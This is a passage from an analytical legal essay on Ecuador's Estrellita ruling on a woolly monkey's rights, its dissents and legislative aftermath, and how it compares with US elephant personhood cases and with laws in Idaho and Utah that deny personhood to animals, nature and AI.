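The judges used the brief and quoted it at length, but the outcomes it sought were not necessarily due to it. Burbano's lawyers had asked for a seizure protocol long before the brief, and the court's own decisions on mangroves and forests had already largely extended the rights of nature to its elements. The judges cited the brief for the claim that each element of nature has intrinsic value. They adopted its argument that protecting only species endangers the individuals that make them up, and reproduced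 its passages about rhinos, jaguars and the number of animals needed to trigger the rights. They also relied on it for information about the slow breeding of woolly monkeys and Estrellita's need for specialised care. Two footnotes quote the Islamabad High Court's ruling on animal rights, which the judges knew from the brief.

Nearly all of this comes from the constitutional half of the brief. The court summarized the brief's evidence about the minds of woolly monkeys but did not make any right depend on intelligence. It cited Pablo Stevenson's statement in a footnote as an example of the expert knowledge that the ministry had ignored.

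When Nuques visited Harvard in February 2025, she said that she had given animals very little thought before the case and was shocked to learn how socially and cognitively complex woolly monkeys are. According to the Harvard Animal Law & Policy Program, she now lives with her first companion animal and is committed to teaching animal law. Perhaps the evidence persuaded her to care about the case, and the constitution provided reasons that six colleagues could endorse. But she was speaking to two of the brief's authors and may have been generous about how much the evidence affected her.

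In the English translation, the date on which a three-judge chamber approved her draft is 12 November 2020, before the court had selected the case. If the year should be 2021, she had a draft about two weeks before the date on the brief and must have added the quotations later. The brief would then have affected the outcome less than her remarks suggest. But the month could also be wrong.

### The two votes against

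Judge Enrique Herrería probably wrote no dissenting opinion. The English translation lists a "dissenting vote" for both him and Corral but includes only her opinion. The Spanish original also ends with her opinion, but it lists a *voto salvado* for Corral and only a *voto en contra*, a vote against, for Herrería. Under the Constitutional Court of Ecuador's rules of procedure, the *Reglamento de Sustanciación de Procesos de Competencia de la Corte Constitucional* (2022), a *voto salvado* is a dissent that the judge issues and signs. So the translator does not seem to have left anything out, and Herrería's reasons are not on record.

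Corral accepted that nature has rights and that wildlife has a right to develop in its natural environment. She even objected to the name "Estrellita", partly because it was a product of the domestication the court condemned. Her main argument was that habeas corpus is for human beings. Under Article 43 of the statute on constitutional remedies, it protects "the person deprived or restricted of liberty", and she cited the Civil Code's rule that persons are human. She wrote that keeping a wild animal without a permit is an offence but does not deprive anyone of personal liberty. If it did, she argued, people could seek habeas corpus for zoo animals, cattle awaiting slaughter or a canary in a cage.

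She also raised a practical objection, similar to the one that had defeated Chucho's case. Ecuadorian law gives a judge 48 hours to resolve a habeas corpus case, but the majority's criteria call for studies of the animal's health, instincts, attachment to people and prospects in the wild.

Burbano's petition asked for a licence, which habeas corpus cannot provide, and for the return of an animal she had kept illegally for eighteen years. The length of time did not make her possession lawful, and Corral saw the petition as an abuse of the procedure. Estrellita had also died before Burbano filed it, so there was no animal to release.

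Corral found the outcome contradictory. The majority agreed with the lower courts that the habeas corpus petition should fail, but revoked their rulings, declared violations and ordered reparations. In her view, reparations are appropriate only when an action is admissible, and the court should have confirmed the lower courts' rulings. She also thought the veterinary reports proved that the years in captivity had killed the monkey, so the state shared no blame.

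On the wording of the law, Corral has the better argument. The majority did not discuss article 43, and its appeal to practical effect is weaker than it looks, because animals not covered by habeas corpus could still have used the action for protection to enforce their rights.

She is less convincing about Burbano's motives. Habeas corpus exists to protect the detainee, and a judge can send the animal to a sanctuary instead of giving it to the person who filed the petition. The exception for legitimate uses also rules out most cases about cattle, though not the one about the canary. The 48-hour limit is a difficulty, but the majority's rules make it less serious than it was in Colombia. Officials must now assess an animal before restricting its movement, and a judge can quickly check whether they did, though finding the animal a new home would still take longer.

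The majority also answered the objection about reparations. The court may exceptionally decide the merits of a selected case if the lower courts have left violations unrepaired and the file contains enough evidence. The majority added that the lower courts, even while refusing habeas corpus, should have responded to the obvious violations by asking the ombudsman to act. This explains why the court looked beyond the petition, but it does not fully answer Corral's objection. If the lower judges only had to notify the ombudsman, it is hard to see why their refusal of habeas corpus had to be revoked. The general holdings about animals have a firmer legal basis, because the constitution expressly empowers the court to make binding precedent in the cases it selects.

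## What has the ruling changed, and what does it show about routes to rights?

Nearly five years after the court ordered an animal rights law, Ecuador still seems not to have one. The ombudsman presented a bill in August 2022, according to the newspaper El Comercio, around the time the six-month deadline ran out. The National Assembly then had two years to debate and approve it.

It is unclear whether the environment ministry ever issued the seizure protocol and the minimum conditions for keepers, which were due within 60 days. Officials have to assess a confiscated animal even without a protocol, because the judgment is binding precedent. But a missing protocol would still matter, because an official seizing an animal is more likely to follow a checklist than to have read a constitutional judgment.

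### The bill in the Assembly

Lostal and colleagues (2024), in *One step forward, two steps back*, describe the ombudsman's draft as the world's first bill to seek rights for all animals through legislation, though they think parts of it worked against its own ideals. The news site Primicias reported that the bill would ban pesticides and rat poison, penalise the display of roast chickens and set a working day for working animals. Food industry representatives said it endangered the country's food supply.

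In July 2024 the Assembly's biodiversity committee approved a milder text that combined the ombudsman's bill with proposals from legislators. Among other changes, it removed the term "animal ethics" from the article on principles. According to Primicias' *Biodiversidad aprueba un 'edulcorado' informe de la polémica ley de defensa*, the committee's chair, Guido Vargas, said the bill came from the ombudsman because of a court ruling and was not his committee's idea.

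The full Assembly held its first debate on 1 August 2024, when the two years had almost run out. Members called the ombudsman's original text "ridiculous" and "illogical", according to Primicias' *Ley de Defensa de los Animales recibe críticas en el Pleno* (2024). They sent the bill back to the committee, which later renamed it the Organic Law of Animal Diversity, dropping "protection" and "defence" from the title. Campaigners marched against the changes in Quito, Guayaquil and other cities, according to Primicias' *Activistas protestan por cambios en la Asamblea al proyecto de Ley* (2025).

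The Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, a database of laws and cases on the rights of nature, lists the bill as not yet enacted. Silva Andrade, Calderón Velásquez and colleagues (2026) still described animal protection in Ecuador as indirect and insufficient, and called for explicit recognition of animals as subjects of rights. Both sources suggest that the Assembly has missed its deadline by more than two years.

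### Use by other courts

The ruling's effect on later cases is hard to trace. In *Estrellita and the possibility of nature-based animal rights*, Bernet Kempers reports 64 rights-of-nature cases in Ecuador by April 2024. But no later order freeing a living animal based on the ruling seems to have attracted wide notice, in Ecuador or abroad.

Scholars have paid the ruling more attention. Montes Franceschini and Stilt (2025), in *Naturalized Rights of Animals, Animalized Rights of Nature*, call it the most important modern decision on either animal rights or the rights of nature. They helped write the brief, so they are hardly neutral, and they exaggerate in saying that no court had previously found animal rights within the rights of nature. In the 2019 cockfighting case, the Quito judge reasoned that roosters have constitutional protection because they are part of nature. In 2011 the Constitutional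 Court itself had endorsed, with little discussion, the president's view that bulls have a right to existence and integrity for the same reason. The court's 2022 ruling added a reasoned rule that binds other courts.

### Elephants in American courts

In its American cases, the Nonhuman Rights Project takes a different route, arguing for personhood on the basis of an animal's mental abilities. In June 2022, less than five months after the Estrellita ruling, New York's highest court decided the case of Happy, the elephant in the Bronx Zoo. According to *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed* (Davis, 2025), this was the first time a state's highest court had considered whether an animal has a legal right.

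Happy lost by five votes to two. The majority worried that recognising a right for Happy could disrupt property rights, farming, medical research and the keeping of pets and service animals. The two dissenters would have recognised her right to liberty under the common law, which judges are supposed to adapt as society changes.

In 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court ruled 6–0 against Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo, five African elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. According to the ABA Journal's *Animal Law*, Justice Maria Berkenkotter wrote that the question "boils down to whether an elephant is a person". She concluded that the five had no standing to bring a habeas corpus claim because an elephant is not a person, and added that the answer did not depend on the judges' regard for "these majestic animals".

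On this reasoning, evidence about elephants' minds hardly matters, because intelligence can help an elephant's case only after a court accepts that "person" might cover an animal. The New York majority's reasons created a different problem, since its worry about farming and research would remain however intelligent Happy was.

Liebman (2026) finds in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that US courts have so far consistently rejected animal personhood, including for a chimpanzee in New York in 2014 and elephants in Connecticut in 2019. The courts have relied on dictionaries, the long exclusion of animals from legal personhood, and what the drafters of constitutions and statutes had in mind. Relying on what drafters had in mind would have kept Mary Hall from becoming a lawyer in 1882. The Hawaii Supreme Court has agreed to hear the next elephant case, but the organisation has little reason for optimism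 given these defeats.

### What each route needs and delivers

| | Personhood based on mental abilities | Rights based on nature |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | A court that will read "person" to include an animal, and expert evidence about the species | A constitution or law that gives nature rights, and a court that will extend them to individuals |
| Covers | Mainly apes, elephants and other animals with complex minds | All wild animals, and possibly domesticated ones |
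| Delivers | Release or transfer of one animal | General rights, duties for officials and access to court |
| Main weakness | A judge can end the case with a definition | Ecological balance and human uses can outweigh the animal |
| Best result | Cecilia's move to a sanctuary | The Estrellita ruling |

The first route needs no new law, so a lawyer can try it almost anywhere that has habeas corpus. The second depends on a provision giving nature rights, which few places have. Liebman counts six countries with some form of rights for nature, along with about seven tribal nations and fifty municipalities in the United States. The American provisions are largely untested, and a federal court has already struck down one in Toledo, Ohio.

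Such a text removes the obstacle that defeated the Colorado elephants' case, so an Ecuadorian judge does not have to decide whether a monkey is a person. Liebman describes a theory by the legal philosopher Visa Kurki that explains how this is possible. On Kurki's view, legal personhood is a cluster of rights, powers and liabilities, and something can hold a few rights without having enough of the cluster to be a person. Under the more traditional theory, anything that holds a right is a legal person, and "subject of rights" means the same thing.

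The rights of nature have also spread faster than animal rights. Montes Franceschini and Stilt think this is mainly because the rights of nature are vague. Someone who supports rights for a river may feel they ought to drive less, but they don't have to change anything, while animal rights campaigners ask people to give up meat, leather and much else. This advantage disappears once somebody works out what the rights require. Ecuador's food producers had much more reason to fight a bill that covered rat poison and roast chickens than a general statement that animals are subjects of rights.

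The first route has produced the better result for an individual animal. Cecilia went to a sanctuary, whereas Estrellita died long before the court found that the state had violated her rights. Bernet Kempers suggests that the greatest change in Ecuador may be procedural, because anyone can now go to court to defend an animal. This is plausible, but it will do little good unless people bring cases while the animals are alive.

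The two routes can also work together. In Ecuador, animals' rights came from the rights of nature, and the judges implicitly accepted that habeas corpus could enforce them. In such a system, evidence about an animal's mind can still help a judge understand how captivity affects a woolly monkey, though it cannot settle whether the monkey has rights.

### Should animal rights stand alone?

Environmental law usually protects species rather than individual animals, which are the concern of animal law. Stilt (2021), in *Rights of Nature, Rights of Animals*, illustrates the conflict with the wild horses of the western United States, which some environmentalists regard as "feral pests" that damage a fragile ecosystem. If a horse's rights come from nature, it is unclear what rights it still has when it harms nature.

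The judges said that the law should protect animals mainly as individuals, but they also allowed officials to eliminate invasive species that threaten the balance of an ecosystem. Serra-Palao (2025), in *Naturaleza, animales, derechos*, doubts that these positions are consistent and thinks the second merely continues the traditional approach of environmental law. He also argues that if animal rights rest on sentience, all sentient animals should share certain rights, and the interspecies principle should not lead to inequality between them.

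The point about sentience depends on his reading of the judgment. He describes the key passage as a call to protect animals as sentient beings, but the English translation refers to their "individuality and intrinsic value", and the court did not make sentience a condition for having rights. The objection about invasive species is stronger, because a right gives an animal very little security if the authorities may override it whenever the animal's species is invasive.

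Bernet Kempers tries to reconcile the two ideas by distinguishing three levels of nature: individuals, collectives such as species and populations, and nature as a whole. A judge deciding on a squirrel's rights would look at what the squirrel is like, whether its species is endangered and how healthy its habitat is. Sentience affects what rights it has but is not the reason it has them. If an invasive species can feel pain, officials should prefer a control method that causes less of it, such as preventing the animals from breeding. Her example is grey squirrels in the United Kingdom.

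This is a sensible way to treat squirrels, and kinder than poison. But it gives no way to weigh the three levels when no gentle method works, and she accepts that an animal from a harmful species may have weaker claims than one from an endangered species, which is not how human rights work. Tom Regan, a philosopher of animal rights, called sacrificing individuals to the good of the whole "environmental fascism."

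Her framework works better for captive animals. She proposes that people have stronger and more specific duties to an animal the more closely it lives with them. They would not have to treat every sick monkey in the forest, where their main duty is to look after the habitat, but they would owe individual care to a monkey living in a house. This fits Estrellita's case much better than the brief's arguments about small populations do.

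The ruling also raises the awkward question of what people owe farmed animals. Domesticated animals depend on people more than other animals do, and Serra-Palao, drawing on the philosopher Clare Palmer, argues that people have special obligations to them because people created that dependence. Yet the judgment is mostly about wild animals and treats farming as legitimate. The legal scholar Anne Peters reads it as implicitly recognising that pigs, cows and poultry have rights that the law may restrict. Marcia Condoy Truyenque, a critic cited by Bernet Kempers, considers the judgment's approach closer to ordinary welfare law.

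On eating animals, Serra-Palao objects that a right to food does not imply a right to any particular food, and he points out that nobody claims a human right to chickpeas. Bernet Kempers agrees that it is dangerous to derive rights from what is natural, and compares the argument to the claim that men may rule over women because they are stronger. But she replies that human judges could distort sentience-based rights as well. They could, but they would need a different excuse, because a theory based on suffering does not rely on the fact that humans are omnivores.

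Montes Franceschini and Stilt want to use the connection with nature to help animals, and they argue that the two movements should attack industrial farming together. Livestock takes up nearly 80% of the world's agricultural land but supplies only 17% of the world's calories, and it accounts for about 14.5% of human greenhouse gas emissions. Serra-Palao draws a related argument from the judgment itself, that intensive farming does not maintain the balance of ecosystems, so the principle of ecological interpretation gives no reason to protect it. But this case is strongest where farming damages forests and the climate, and a factory farm could answer much of it by cutting its emissions and using less land, without giving its chickens any more room.

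Animal rights that did not depend on the rights of nature would avoid some of these problems, but they would need a legal basis and a defensible line, probably at sentience, between animals that have rights and those that do not. The judges had four articles on nature and none on the rights of animals, so their decision to start with nature is understandable. The Assembly has more freedom. The ombudsman described the bill as protecting animals as elements of nature, while what appears to be its explanatory text, in the Constitutional Court of Ecuador's online files, refers to their sentience, self-awareness and dignity. A law could use both grounds and give some protection even to animals that are of no use to an ecosystem.

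### Beyond living things

The judges' comparison with states and companies answers the objection that only humans can have rights. That answer applies to any nonhuman, but it gives no reason to grant rights to a particular one. The judges included animals because animals are part of nature, a reason that does not extend to machines, even conscious ones. In *Rights for Robots* (2020), Joshua Gellers nevertheless uses the law on animals and nature to ask when a robot might have rights. He is impatient with what he calls a "rather stale debate" about which human trait an animal must have. The ethical case for AI rights that Liebman describes still relies on such traits, including consciousness and sentience, so it resembles the argument for Happy more than the one for Estrellita. Abeba Birhane, Jelle van Dijk and Frank Pasquale call the idea of robot rights a "smoke screen" that distracts from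 the harm that AI and robotics already do to people and the environment.

Two American states have passed laws against legal personhood for both animals and nature. Idaho's 2022 law, which appears in the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), denies personhood to nonhuman animals, AI, features of the environment and objects in general, but expressly preserves the status of existing companies. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for a longer list, which includes AI, animals, plants, bodies of water, weather and astronomical objects.

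The idea of rights for animals and nature had alarmed the sponsors of both laws. In Idaho, Representative Tammy Nichols said that the agriculture industry had brought the matter to her. She told a committee that an orangutan had come to Florida from a country that had made it a person, on the understanding that it would keep that status. She was probably thinking of Sandra, but an Argentine court had removed Sandra's declaration of personhood before the orangutan left the country. Nichols also had to correct her first draft because it denied personhood to "animals", a term that arguably includes people. In Utah, Inside Climate News' *Utah Legislature Takes Aim at Rights of Nature Movement* reports that campaigners wanted legislation to recognise the Great Salt Lake's right to exist. The sponsor of Utah's law also cited Happy's case.

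The laws may differ in how much they block. Idaho's law does not define personhood, so on Kurki's theory an animal there could still hold a particular right without being a person. Utah's law defines personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or of any other person, which makes that argument harder.

American judges often say that any change in the status of animals is a matter for the legislature. Liebman, who runs an animal law programme, thinks these two episodes show why courts should not leave common-law questions to politicians. They show that legislators can be careless, but a poor debate in Idaho does not prove that judges would decide better, and Ecuador's experience suggests that a court has limited effect without a willing legislature. The Nonhuman Rights Project sued Utah in January 2025, arguing that its law takes away a power that belongs to the courts.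 In May a trial court dismissed the claim as unsuitable for a court to decide, without settling whether the law is valid.
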